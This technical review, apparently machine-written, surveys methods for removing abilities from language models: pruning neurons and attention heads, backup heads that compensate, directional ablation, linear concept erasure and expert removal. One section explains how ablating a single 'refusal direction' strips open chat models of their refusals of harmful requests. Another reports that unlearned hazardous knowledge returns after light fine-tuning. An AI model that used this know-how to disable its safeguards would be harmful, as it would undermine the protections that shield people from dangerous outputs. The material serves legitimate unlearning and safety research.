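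In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence on how compensation varies with model size. They used the task with Mary and John on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. When they ablated the ten most important heads for retrieving the name, the rest of the network made up for about 80% of the loss in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Because the ten heads contribute more in some models than in others, they also ran a test that removed a similar amount from each model, about 0.8 logits. On their figures, the three smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, recovered all of the loss or more. The 2.8-billion model recovered 46%, and the two largest 32%.

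Part of the reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the correct name more. Two of its heads lower that name's advantage over the wrong one by about 1.1 logits, and they do so less when the name's signal weakens. The corresponding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model subtract only 0.2 logits, so weakening their suppression can restore little of the advantage.

The largest model still has backups, however. Gupta and colleagues ablated its retrieval heads while preventing 34 of the heads that normally respond from changing their outputs. The loss was 0.88 logits, compared with 0.58 when those heads could respond, and slightly more than the 0.85 that the ablated heads had contributed. Other changes in the network may cancel much of what the backups add, though the researchers did not test this. The trend also does not show that compensation disappears in much larger models or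 on other tasks.

Some abilities may have no small set of backup connections. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to represent whether something is animate. After removing the smallest set that reproduced most of the behaviour, the study searched the remaining connections for a replacement and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

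### Consequences for removing a capability

Ablating one part at a time can miss the parts a developer needs to remove. Suppose heads A and B can each add 0.5 to the correct logit, but B does so only when A is missing. Ablating either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, because B takes over when A is removed and is inactive when A is present. Ablating both lowers the logit by 0.5. A developer who ranked heads by their individual effects would put both at the bottom and keep them.

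Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair when the aim is to find the main parts behind a behaviour. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides some of their effect. Removing a capability also requires finding the backups, because one that the developer misses can keep the capability working.

Backups can be found by scoring the remaining parts again after each round of pruning, since a backup's importance may become visible only once the main part is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small this way. Its accuracy depends on removing the right heads first. When one irrelevant head was removed along with the correct ones, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 92% of the time. With four irrelevant heads, the figure fell to 74%, where 50% would be chance.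 A developer who has cut many unrelated parts may therefore have made the remaining backups harder to find.

Self-repair can also hide damage to abilities the developer wants to keep. A stable score on the retain set may mean that the ablated parts didn't contribute to those abilities, or that other parts are compensating for their loss. In the second case, another round of pruning could do much more harm than the developer would expect from the first.

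A model may already have a backup for an ablated part before any retraining begins. If it regains an ability after a few training steps, the training may have strengthened that backup rather than taught the ability again. Training can also increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John and found that self-repair for one of the model's name movers grew as training went on.

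## Removing neurons and attention heads

Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability with a method they call selective pruning. They deleted neurons that were far more active on the forget set than on the retain set, working in small batches. After each batch they rescored the remaining neurons, partly to catch backup neurons that take over the function of deleted ones.

### Selective pruning, step by step

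First they run the model on a sample of each dataset, enough for 100,000 next-token predictions, and record each neuron's activation, *z*, at every prediction. They then reduce each neuron's activations on a dataset to a single number, its importance. They tried four versions:

- frequency: the share of tokens on which z is above zero
- mean absolute value: the average of |z|
- root mean square: the square root of the average of z²
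- standard deviation: the typical distance of z from its own average

The first three importance measures treat zero as a neuron's default value and score how often or how far the neuron departs from it. The standard deviation is instead based on the idea that a neuron with a constant output carries no information. A neuron whose activation is always 3 would get an importance of 3 from the mean absolute value but 0 from the standard deviation. Frequency does not suit attention neurons because they have no nonlinearity to turn negative values into zero. The mean absolute value most consistently performed well, so Pochinkov and Schoots use it for most of their results.

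The next step compares the two datasets:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has a mean absolute activation of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on general text, and another has 2.0 on code and 1.6 on general text. The first scores about 9 and the second about 1.25, so the method would delete the first neuron before the second, even though the second is more than twice as active on code.

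Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, run both samples through the pruned model, recalculate the scores and delete the next 2%. In their experiments they continued for 50 rounds, until no neurons were left, to see how the damage progressed. A developer would stop earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain set had fallen by a preset amount.

Re-scoring mattered less than the theory of backups might suggest. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, deleting neurons by their original ranking at first worked slightly better than re-scoring, though the difference was close to the statistical error. Later, the original ranking became unreliable, and deleting more neurons sometimes raised coding accuracy.

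The procedure involves no training, and all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. However, its scores measure how active a neuron is, not how much it affects the output, so they may not show where a capability is located.

### How much programming ability it removed

In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, lowering accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. The early deletions were the most selective. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by around 35%, seven times as much. Over the next 15 points of loss on general text, accuracy on code fell by another 45 points, only three times as much. A 20% loss of accuracy on general text is large for a general-purpose model, so a developer would probably have to stop deleting while much of the coding accuracy remained.

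Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly with its first guess. Code contains many line breaks, brackets and other common tokens, which could distort the results. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the measurement without the 50 most common tokens, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten guesses. On this measure, the pruning looked slightly more selective. They did not test whether the pruned models could still write a working program.

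The results also depend on how similar the removed ability is to the one being kept. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. This is discouraging for removing dual-use knowledge, because separating dangerous virology from vaccine research is probably more like separating Python from other code.

Removing a tendency did less harm to the model's general performance than removing a capability. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. This result concerns how often the model produces toxic text, so it isn't evidence that the model lost the ability to produce it.

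Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test this by relearning, because they thought retraining large models would take too much compute. This is a serious gap, since pruned concepts can return after a little retraining. They also leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to process text formatted as code. Their results therefore show only that pruning lowered the model's score on the forget set.

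### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons and attention neurons in separate experiments. For each, they looked for the point at which the fall in accuracy on code exceeded the fall on general text by the most. These were the largest gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
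| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

A large gap does not mean that the damage to general text was small. Falls of 80% on code and 20% on text give a gap of 60 percentage points, and so do falls of 95% and 35%.

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in every model except Pythia, which is also the only one of the four trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make networks more redundant and abilities harder to separate. They suggest instead that dropout makes individual neurons specialise, and they propose applying it to attention neurons as well. But the models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout and then prune both.

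Another possible disadvantage of attention neurons is that they pass through no nonlinearity, so a single one may be no more meaningful than a single entry of the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots re-expressed the heads along mathematically cleaner axes before pruning, but this did not help.

### Deleting whole heads

Attention heads look like natural units to remove, and early work suggested that models can do without many of them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They set one head's output to zero at a time. Only eight of these deletions changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

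Because one head may compensate for the removal of another, Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. They estimated a head's importance from how much the loss would change if they slightly reduced its output. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, an early language model from Google, with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

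Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate left open:

total loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

Raising λ closes more gates. In an English–Russian translation model, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads this way lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. But the encoder's other weights kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over functions from the removed ones. The result shows how few heads the model needs after it adapts, and the original model may have used many more.

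Both studies aimed to preserve an ability, so they deleted the heads that mattered least. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces this redundancy in a simple theoretical model that can be pruned to about one head for each hidden feature in the data. Because of this redundancy, someone who wants to remove an ability may achieve nothing by deleting most of the heads if they miss the few that matter.

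Pochinkov and Schoots found that deleting whole attention heads worked less well for removing programming ability than deleting neurons. They scored each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons. After 20 rounds in Pythia-1.4B, the largest gap between code and general text was 18.9 points for heads, 37.4 for attention neurons and 38.7 for feed-forward neurons. In OPT-1.3B, the gaps were 15.1, 37.6 and 65.6. These figures use top-ten accuracy, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

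They do not explain the difference, but a head contains many neurons, and averaging over them can hide the specialised ones. Suppose a head has 64 neurons. Eight of them have an importance of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on text, and the other 56 have 0.5 on both. The eight score about 9 each, but the head's averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so it scores only 1.2. Deleting the head would remove the eight specialised neurons along with 56 general ones.

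A single head can also have several functions. In Voita and colleagues' model, some of the heads that survived pruning each linked both subjects to verbs and verbs to objects. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work in which a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads, so that heads do not behave like separate modules.

### Abilities that depend on a few heads

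In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model needs for mathematics, writing code, swearing or rhyming. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing five heads lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60% and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

Finding those heads by brute force is expensive. In a model with 1,024 heads, testing every head in each of five rounds would take about 5,100 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead ablate random groups of heads and record the model's accuracy each time. They then fit a linear model,

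accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the ablated heads + noise

with a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones to delete. This needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations. It may also pick up some backups that single-head tests miss, because a random group sometimes contains both a head and its backup. However, the linear model treats any interaction between heads as noise, so it cannot represent a backup directly.

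Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", whose deletion damages many abilities, so a developer has to check that the heads chosen for deletion are not among them. The specialised heads are necessary for a task but not sufficient. When the researchers kept those heads and deleted most of the others, the model did poorly at the task. A model can therefore depend on five heads for mathematics while much of what it needs for mathematics is elsewhere. Deleting the five heads lowers the score, but retraining might only need to build a way around them. Bair and colleagues damaged the models to find the heads, not to remove knowledge reliably.

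In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, and it shows how much the definition of an ability matters. For years, researchers attributed it mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

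Ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples. But heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so some of the damage from ablating induction heads might come from function-vector heads among them. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still did substantial harm.

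The ranking changes under an older measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in the models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. A developer who chose which heads to remove using one measure could therefore leave the other form of in-context learning largely intact.

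Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide in-context learning into recognizing the task and learning it, and attribute each to different attention heads. If a prompt contains eight film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and a ninth without a label, task-recognition heads shift the model's output towards those two labels, and task-learning heads shift it towards the correct one. Ablating the top 3% of task-recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

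The first ablation, like the removal of Chinchilla's letter-copying heads, makes accuracy collapse because the model no longer answers in the expected form. But ablating the same recognition heads had little effect when Yang and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, so a developer who tested only the original labels would have overestimated what the ablation removed.

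### Abilities spread over many heads

Other results suggest that ablating a small set of heads is not enough to remove in-context learning. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads write the category of each example sentence into the residual stream at that sentence's label. About 90 heads in later layers then match the new sentence against those categories and copy the corresponding label. No head in the first group accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six heads from that group did no more than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

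About two dozen heads pushed the model away from whichever label came last. Ablating them nearly tripled the model's average preference for the correct label over the wrong one, although it also biased the model towards the most recent label. Removing heads that are involved in a skill can therefore strengthen that skill.

Removing a skill that is spread across many attention heads can severely damage the whole model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better GPT-2 Large predicts a random sequence of tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 3.6% of this advantage, apparently because other heads compensated. Ablating 184 of the model's 720 heads removed all of it, but raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120.

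These findings show that a developer cannot assume that five heads will be enough, though they do not directly contradict those of Bair and colleagues, who studied different tasks and models. Tendencies may again be easier to remove than skills. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), masking 2–4% of the heads was enough to suppress models' tendency to let sentences in the prompt skew their answers. Masking the heads involved in this tendency across different kinds of question lowered accuracy on questions without any context by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

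### Neurons with several functions

The main objection to deleting neurons is that many of them serve more than one ability. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, looked at two neurons in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, while the model worked on Python exercises and school mathematics. GPT-4 sorted the tokens that activated each neuron into categories. Both neurons responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, but they also responded to numbers. Deleting them to remove the model's programming ability could therefore harm its arithmetic.

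Li, Sun and Weng offer an alternative, called Neuron Adjust, which shifts a neuron's value instead of deleting the neuron. They record the values that enter the neuron's nonlinearity on the forget and retain sets, and approximate each set of values with a bell curve. Let μf and σf be the mean and standard deviation on the forget set, and μr and σr those on the retain set. While the model is running, the method checks whether the current value, *v*, is more likely under the forget curve. If so, it usually replaces *v* with

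v′ = μr − σr (v − μf) / σf

The probability of a replacement is pf / (pf + pr), where pf and pr are the heights of the two curves at *v*. Suppose the means are 4 on code and 2 on mathematics, both standard deviations are 1, and the current value is 5. Because 5 is one standard deviation above the mean for code, its replacement is 1, which is one standard deviation below the mean for mathematics. The method makes this replacement with a probability of about 98%. A value of 2 would stay as it is, so the neuron can continue to contribute to mathematics.

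They applied this to the 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons whose averages differed most between the two sets, in four models from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B. Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting, with little change in MMLU scores. For comparison, they also tried selective pruning, which removed mathematical ability and preserved coding. When they used it to remove coding and preserve mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons.

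Neuron Adjust does not fully solve the problem of shared neurons, because it treats each neuron separately. In Llama 3 8B, adjusting 5% of the neurons worked well for removing reading comprehension in English, Spanish or Hindi, but removing it in German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic significantly reduced comprehension of at least one other language. MMLU scores fell by less than 5% in these experiments, which suggests that this general test missed damage to related skills.

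The paper's most impressive results come from a different method, Key Space Detection. In Llama 3 70B, it reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 47.5% to 8.1% and on Python exercises from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%. The method detects the pattern of activations that usually accompanies a skill and replaces the answer with an error message, much like an output filter, without removing anything from the model. Neuron Adjust changes the model's computation, but it too leaves the weights untouched, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the adjustment.

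### What pruners can reply

Selective pruning already accounts for shared neurons to some degree. A neuron that is equally active on both datasets scores about 1, so the method keeps it until most of the specialised neurons are gone. The results Pochinkov and Schoots report would also be hard to explain if no neurons were specialised. Where specialisation is weak, they hope developers can encourage it during training, for example with dropout.

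Sparing the shared neurons protects other abilities but leaves part of the unwanted one in place. In the earlier example, the neuron with an activation of 2.0 on code remains, along with whatever it contributes to programming. Ablating units smaller than heads reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it if abilities share single neurons. The neurons behind a skill may also be scattered across many layers and, in a mixture-of-experts model, across many experts.

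The collapse after deleting 0.01% of neurons is harder to interpret. Li, Sun and Weng attribute it to neurons that coding and mathematics share. Pochinkov and Schoots saw a similar collapse in Llama 2 7B. After two rounds in which they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and some attention neurons, the model scored 0% on MMLU, far below chance, and its perplexity exceeded 100,000. Deleting attention neurons alone did not cause this. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect they had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations that the model's normalisation depends on.

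If a handful of critical neurons caused both collapses, a developer could identify them in advance and exclude them from pruning. That would not help if the collapses happened because coding and mathematics share many neurons. The choice of retain set may also have contributed. Li, Sun and Weng used only school mathematics problems as the retain set when they pruned coding, so the scores did not reflect other kinds of text. Repeating the experiment with a broad retain set and the critical neurons protected would help to separate these explanations.

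## Removing a direction

When the neurons behind an ability are scattered over many layers, a developer can ablate a direction instead, whichever parts write along it.

Take grammatical number, the difference between "dog" and "dogs". Suppose *r* is a unit vector in the residual stream, and r · x is usually higher when the vector *x* belongs to a plural noun. The aim is to find a new vector, *x′*, that has nothing along *r* and otherwise stays as close to *x* as possible. Any change at right angles to *r* would disturb other information without affecting r · x, so the smallest edit subtracts some multiple *c* of *r*. Since r · r = 1, the amount left along *r* is r · x − c, which is zero when c = r · x. Directional ablation therefore uses the projection

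x′ = x − r (r · x)

If *x* = (3, 1, 2) and *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the amount of *x* along *r* is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times *r* from *x* leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). The third entry of *x* doesn't change because that entry of *r* is 0.

### Editing activations or weights

A developer can compute this projection while the model runs, each time a block adds something to the stream. Like Neuron Adjust, this leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not suit an open-weight model.

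The alternative is to build the projection into the weights. A block adds a vector of the form Wh + b to the stream, where *h* holds the block's internal activations, *W* is its output matrix and *b* is a bias. The developer replaces these with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ) W and b′ = (I − rrᵀ) b

Here *I* is the identity matrix and rrᵀ extracts a vector's component along *r*, so multiplying by I − rrᵀ applies the projection. The edited block can then no longer write along *r*. The stream is a sum, and projecting a sum is the same as projecting each term and then adding. If none of the terms has a component along *r*, the edited model therefore gives the same outputs as the original model with the projection applied after every addition.

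This works only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the lookup table for tokens, any table of position vectors, the output matrices of all attention and feed-forward blocks, and their biases. Suppose the developer misses one feed-forward block, and a neuron in it with output weights (1, 2, 0) responds to plural nouns. Those weights have a component of 2.2 along *r*, so an activation of 3 writes 6.6 along it, and every later layer can read grammatical number from the stream again. The edit would have changed the weights to (−0.32, 0.24, 0), which write nothing along *r*. Missing a bias does less harm, because a bias adds the same amount on every token and so carries no information about which nouns are plural.

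Projecting the activations at a single layer has a similar weakness. It removes whatever earlier layers wrote along *r*, but later layers can write there again.

### Choosing a value other than zero

The projection sets the amount along *r* to zero, which may be an abnormal value for a direction just as it can be for a neuron. Suppose singular nouns average 1 along *r* and plural nouns average 3. Projection gives every noun a value of 0, which lies further towards the singular end than the average singular noun. A mean-preserving projection avoids this by removing only the departure from the average vector, *μ*:

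x′ = x − r (r · (x − μ))

If singular and plural nouns are equally common, r · μ = 2. The noun in the example has a value of 2.6 along *r*, so the edit subtracts 0.6 times *r* and leaves (2.64, 0.52, 2). Every noun now has a value of 2 along *r*. Both versions remove the same information, since each gives all nouns the same value along *r*, but the mean-preserving version leaves the stream closer to what later layers normally receive. A developer can build this version into the weights by adding suitable constants to the biases.

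The difference can determine whether the model still works. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that the zero vector is not a natural default, because typical activations are often far from it and some level of a behaviour is usually present. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV v5 family, plain projection produced strings of numbers and word fragments. The text was fluent when a corrected version moved activations to the average over examples without the behaviour, rather than to zero or the average over all examples. The paper reported such a collapse only in this model, and plain projection had a much milder effect in Llama 2.

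### What linear erasure guarantees

Projecting out *r* makes that direction useless for telling singular from plural, but other directions may carry the same information. If plural nouns also tend to have a higher third entry, a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant) can use that entry instead.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects out the direction it uses. It then trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common category. To remove associations between words and gender, they applied it to GloVe, an older system that assigns one fixed vector to each word. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated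 words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender in these vectors.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for success. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average vector. This is because a linear predictor's average output for plural nouns depends only on their average vector. If singular nouns have the same average vector, the predictor's average output is the same for both categories, and it can do no better than a constant guess under standard measures of error such as cross-entropy.

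For a concept with two categories, removing the one direction along which the two averages differ is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. So INLP removes many directions partly because of how the method works, and their number does not show how many dimensions the concept needs.

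Removing a concept with more categories requires deleting more dimensions, up to one fewer than the number of categories. *LEACE* deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech from BERT. INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It preserves the mean and accounts for correlations between entries. Suppose the averages for singular and plural nouns differ only in the first entry, and the first entry tends to be half the second when both are measured from their means. A mean-preserving projection sets the first entry to its mean for every noun, while LEACE sets it to half the second entry, the best linear guess from the remaining information.

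### What can survive linear erasure

Even with this guarantee, a simple rule can sometimes tell the categories apart better than chance. Suppose singular nouns take the values 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and plural nouns take −1, −1 and 2. Both categories average zero, but a rule that calls positive values singular and negative values plural is right two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still help rank examples when the averages are equal.

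Nonlinear classifiers can recover much more. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer still identified the gender association of words with 85.0% accuracy. For example, suppose singular nouns all have values near 0 along some direction, while half the plural nouns are at −3 and the other half at 3. The averages are equal, but two neurons can detect the plurals, one responding to large positive values and the other to large negative ones. A language model's feed-forward blocks are nonlinear too, so they could also use information that remains in this form.

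Some newer methods try to block nonlinear readers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much useful information is lost as protection against nonlinear readers increases, and finds that the loss is smaller in more capable models, whose representations are better separated. *LEACE* conjectures that no eraser can stop every nonlinear reader without doing other damage, unless its designer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. But the paper points to evidence that neural networks represent many features linearly, in which case linear erasure might remove most of what a model uses.

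Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within parts of the data. The same paper removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before the removal, a classifier that predicted each person's profession was more accurate for one gender than the other in many professions. The removal reduced the typical gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised the right profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158, although a linear classifier could no longer detect gender from the representations as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender may be unreadable across all professions together but still readable among, say, nurses.

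Later layers in a transformer can also work out the concept again. After the projection, grammatical number may no longer be linearly readable from the stream at "dogs", but the stream still identifies the word. A later layer that has learned that "dogs" is plural can write this along another direction. Editing one layer also changes the activations that reach the next, so erasers fitted separately on the intact model may fail when applied together. LEACE therefore fits one eraser at a time, starting at the first layer and running the edited activations forward before fitting the next. Even this removes only what is linearly readable at each layer.

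### The refusal direction

The best-known result from removing a direction concerns refusal, which is a disposition rather than a capability. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model largely governed whether it refused a request. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed that direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a list of yoga's health benefits, which a model declined because it said yoga could be dangerous.

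Removing a direction from the residual stream cannot add knowledge to a model, so whatever the models knew about subjects they had refused to discuss was already in their weights. The ablation removed their tendency to withhold answers and had little effect on their other abilities.

It makes sense that one direction can control refusal, since a single number can represent the choice between refusing and answering. Knowledge of virology, however, consists of thousands of separate facts, and projecting out a direction removes only one number from each token's vector.

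### Whether a broad skill can be a direction

Nearly every prediction depends on grammar, so removing grammatical information damages almost everything a language model does rather than a single capability. *LEACE* reports that linearly erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect. In Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would score on the same text using only how common each token is.

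A field of knowledge such as virology raises the opposite problem. If one direction indicates that a text is about viruses, removing it might make the model worse at recognising the subject. But the facts could remain in the feed-forward weights, and the words of a question might still be enough to retrieve them. Removing several dimensions may not help either. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, the skill of responding to check was barely harder to reteach after removing an eight-dimensional subspace involved in it than after removing a random one.

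Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, come closer to testing the idea on hazardous knowledge, though none of their directions represents biology or cybersecurity. They took directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and used them to make models forget the material that WMDP tests. Their method, representational ablation, retrains some feed-forward weights in three early layers. On texts from the forget set, it pushes each activation *x* towards the target

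x − c (r · x) r

and on texts from the retain set it keeps activations close to their original values. With c = 1, the target would be the projection described above. But for truthfulness in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, they set *c* to 50. An activation with 2 along *r* then has a target of 2 − 100 = −98. Despite its name, the method pushes activations far past zero, so it resembles RMU more than the removal of a direction. A companion method, representational addition, pushes activations towards their original value plus a fixed amount of *r*.

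Representational ablation with the truthfulness direction lowered Zephyr's average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 32.9%, and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 52.0%. It also made the model less truthful, reducing its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 26.1%. Ablation with a random direction lowered the WMDP average only to 50.2%.

Dang and colleagues attribute this difference to the meaning of the direction, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular concept. By their formula, the chance of an overlap greater than 0.1 in a stream with 4,096 dimensions is less than three in a billion. But the strength of the push also seems to matter. Assuming each random direction used the same *c* as the concept beside it, WMDP scores with random directions fell steadily as *c* rose, from 52.1% at 40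 to 43.8% at 90 and 37.7% at 120. At 120, the sentiment direction lowered WMDP only slightly further, to 35.4%, and did more harm to MMLU (49.5%, against 53.8% with the random direction). Forgetting may therefore depend less on what the direction represents than the comparison for truthfulness suggests.

The researchers also ablated a concept direction while the model was running, without retraining. As they made the intervention stronger, scores on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell together. The direction affected truthfulness but gave no selective control over hazardous knowledge.

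The retrained models had not lost that knowledge either. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned them on five texts from the biology forget set. Before and after this fine-tuning, Zephyr's scores on WMDP biology, in per cent, were:

| Direction | Ablation, before | Ablation, after | Addition, before | Addition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 39.8 | 63.8 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Sentiment | 38.8 | 58.1 | 26.5 | 29.1 |
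| Refusal | 48.3 | 61.5 | 26.2 | 44.8 |
| Random | 60.5 | 62.9 | 26.8 | 59.0 |

The original model scored 63.9%, so fine-tuning on five texts undid almost all the effect of ablating the truthfulness direction. Those texts could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts instead had nearly the same effect, raising the biology score from 39.8% to 63.0%.

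Adding the truthfulness direction looks more durable, since the score stayed near chance after fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning lowered that model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it may have damaged the model instead of testing whether the knowledge remained. Another intervention, which removed the average difference between the edited and original models' activations, brought the biology score back to 62.8%. Dang and colleagues accept that both methods may only mask knowledge. They designed the methods to study side effects, not to remove knowledge permanently.

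Two of their other experiments look more like the removal of a skill. One used a direction that separates prompts asking for an answer in French from prompts that do not specify a language. After representational ablation, a language detector found French in 26% of Zephyr's answers to requests for French, down from 99%. The detector's rate for the intact model's ordinary English answers was similar (22%), so the ablated model had largely stopped following the request, though it may still have been able to write French.

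In the other experiment, the direction separated prompts with five worked mathematics problems from prompts with none. Ablating it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics, with the worked problems in the prompt, from 81.8% to 1.4%. The intact model scored 10.1% without worked problems, so ignoring them would not explain the whole drop. The edited model may have lost some mathematical ability, but its MMLU score also fell, from 71.8% to 57.1%, which suggests wider damage. Dang and colleagues tested recovery only on WMDP and MMLU, so a few examples might restore the mathematics just as easily.

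## Removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model

When a developer deletes an expert, the router sends that expert's tokens to other experts instead. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, give the formula for the output of a mixture-of-experts layer. If *x* is the content of the residual stream at some token, the layer adds to it

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the router's score, or logit, for expert *i* and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. Both sums cover only the *K* experts with the highest logits, so the weights gᵢ always add up to 1.

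Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token, and K = 2. The router selects A and B and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a developer deletes A, the router selects B and C. The weights depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is still 1, so B now gets 0.73 and C gets 0.27. B's weight has almost tripled, and C now contributes to a token it previously had no effect on. The router always substitutes another expert for the deleted one, whereas deleting a neuron just removes its term from the sum. Whether an ability disappears therefore depends on how well B and C can replace A.

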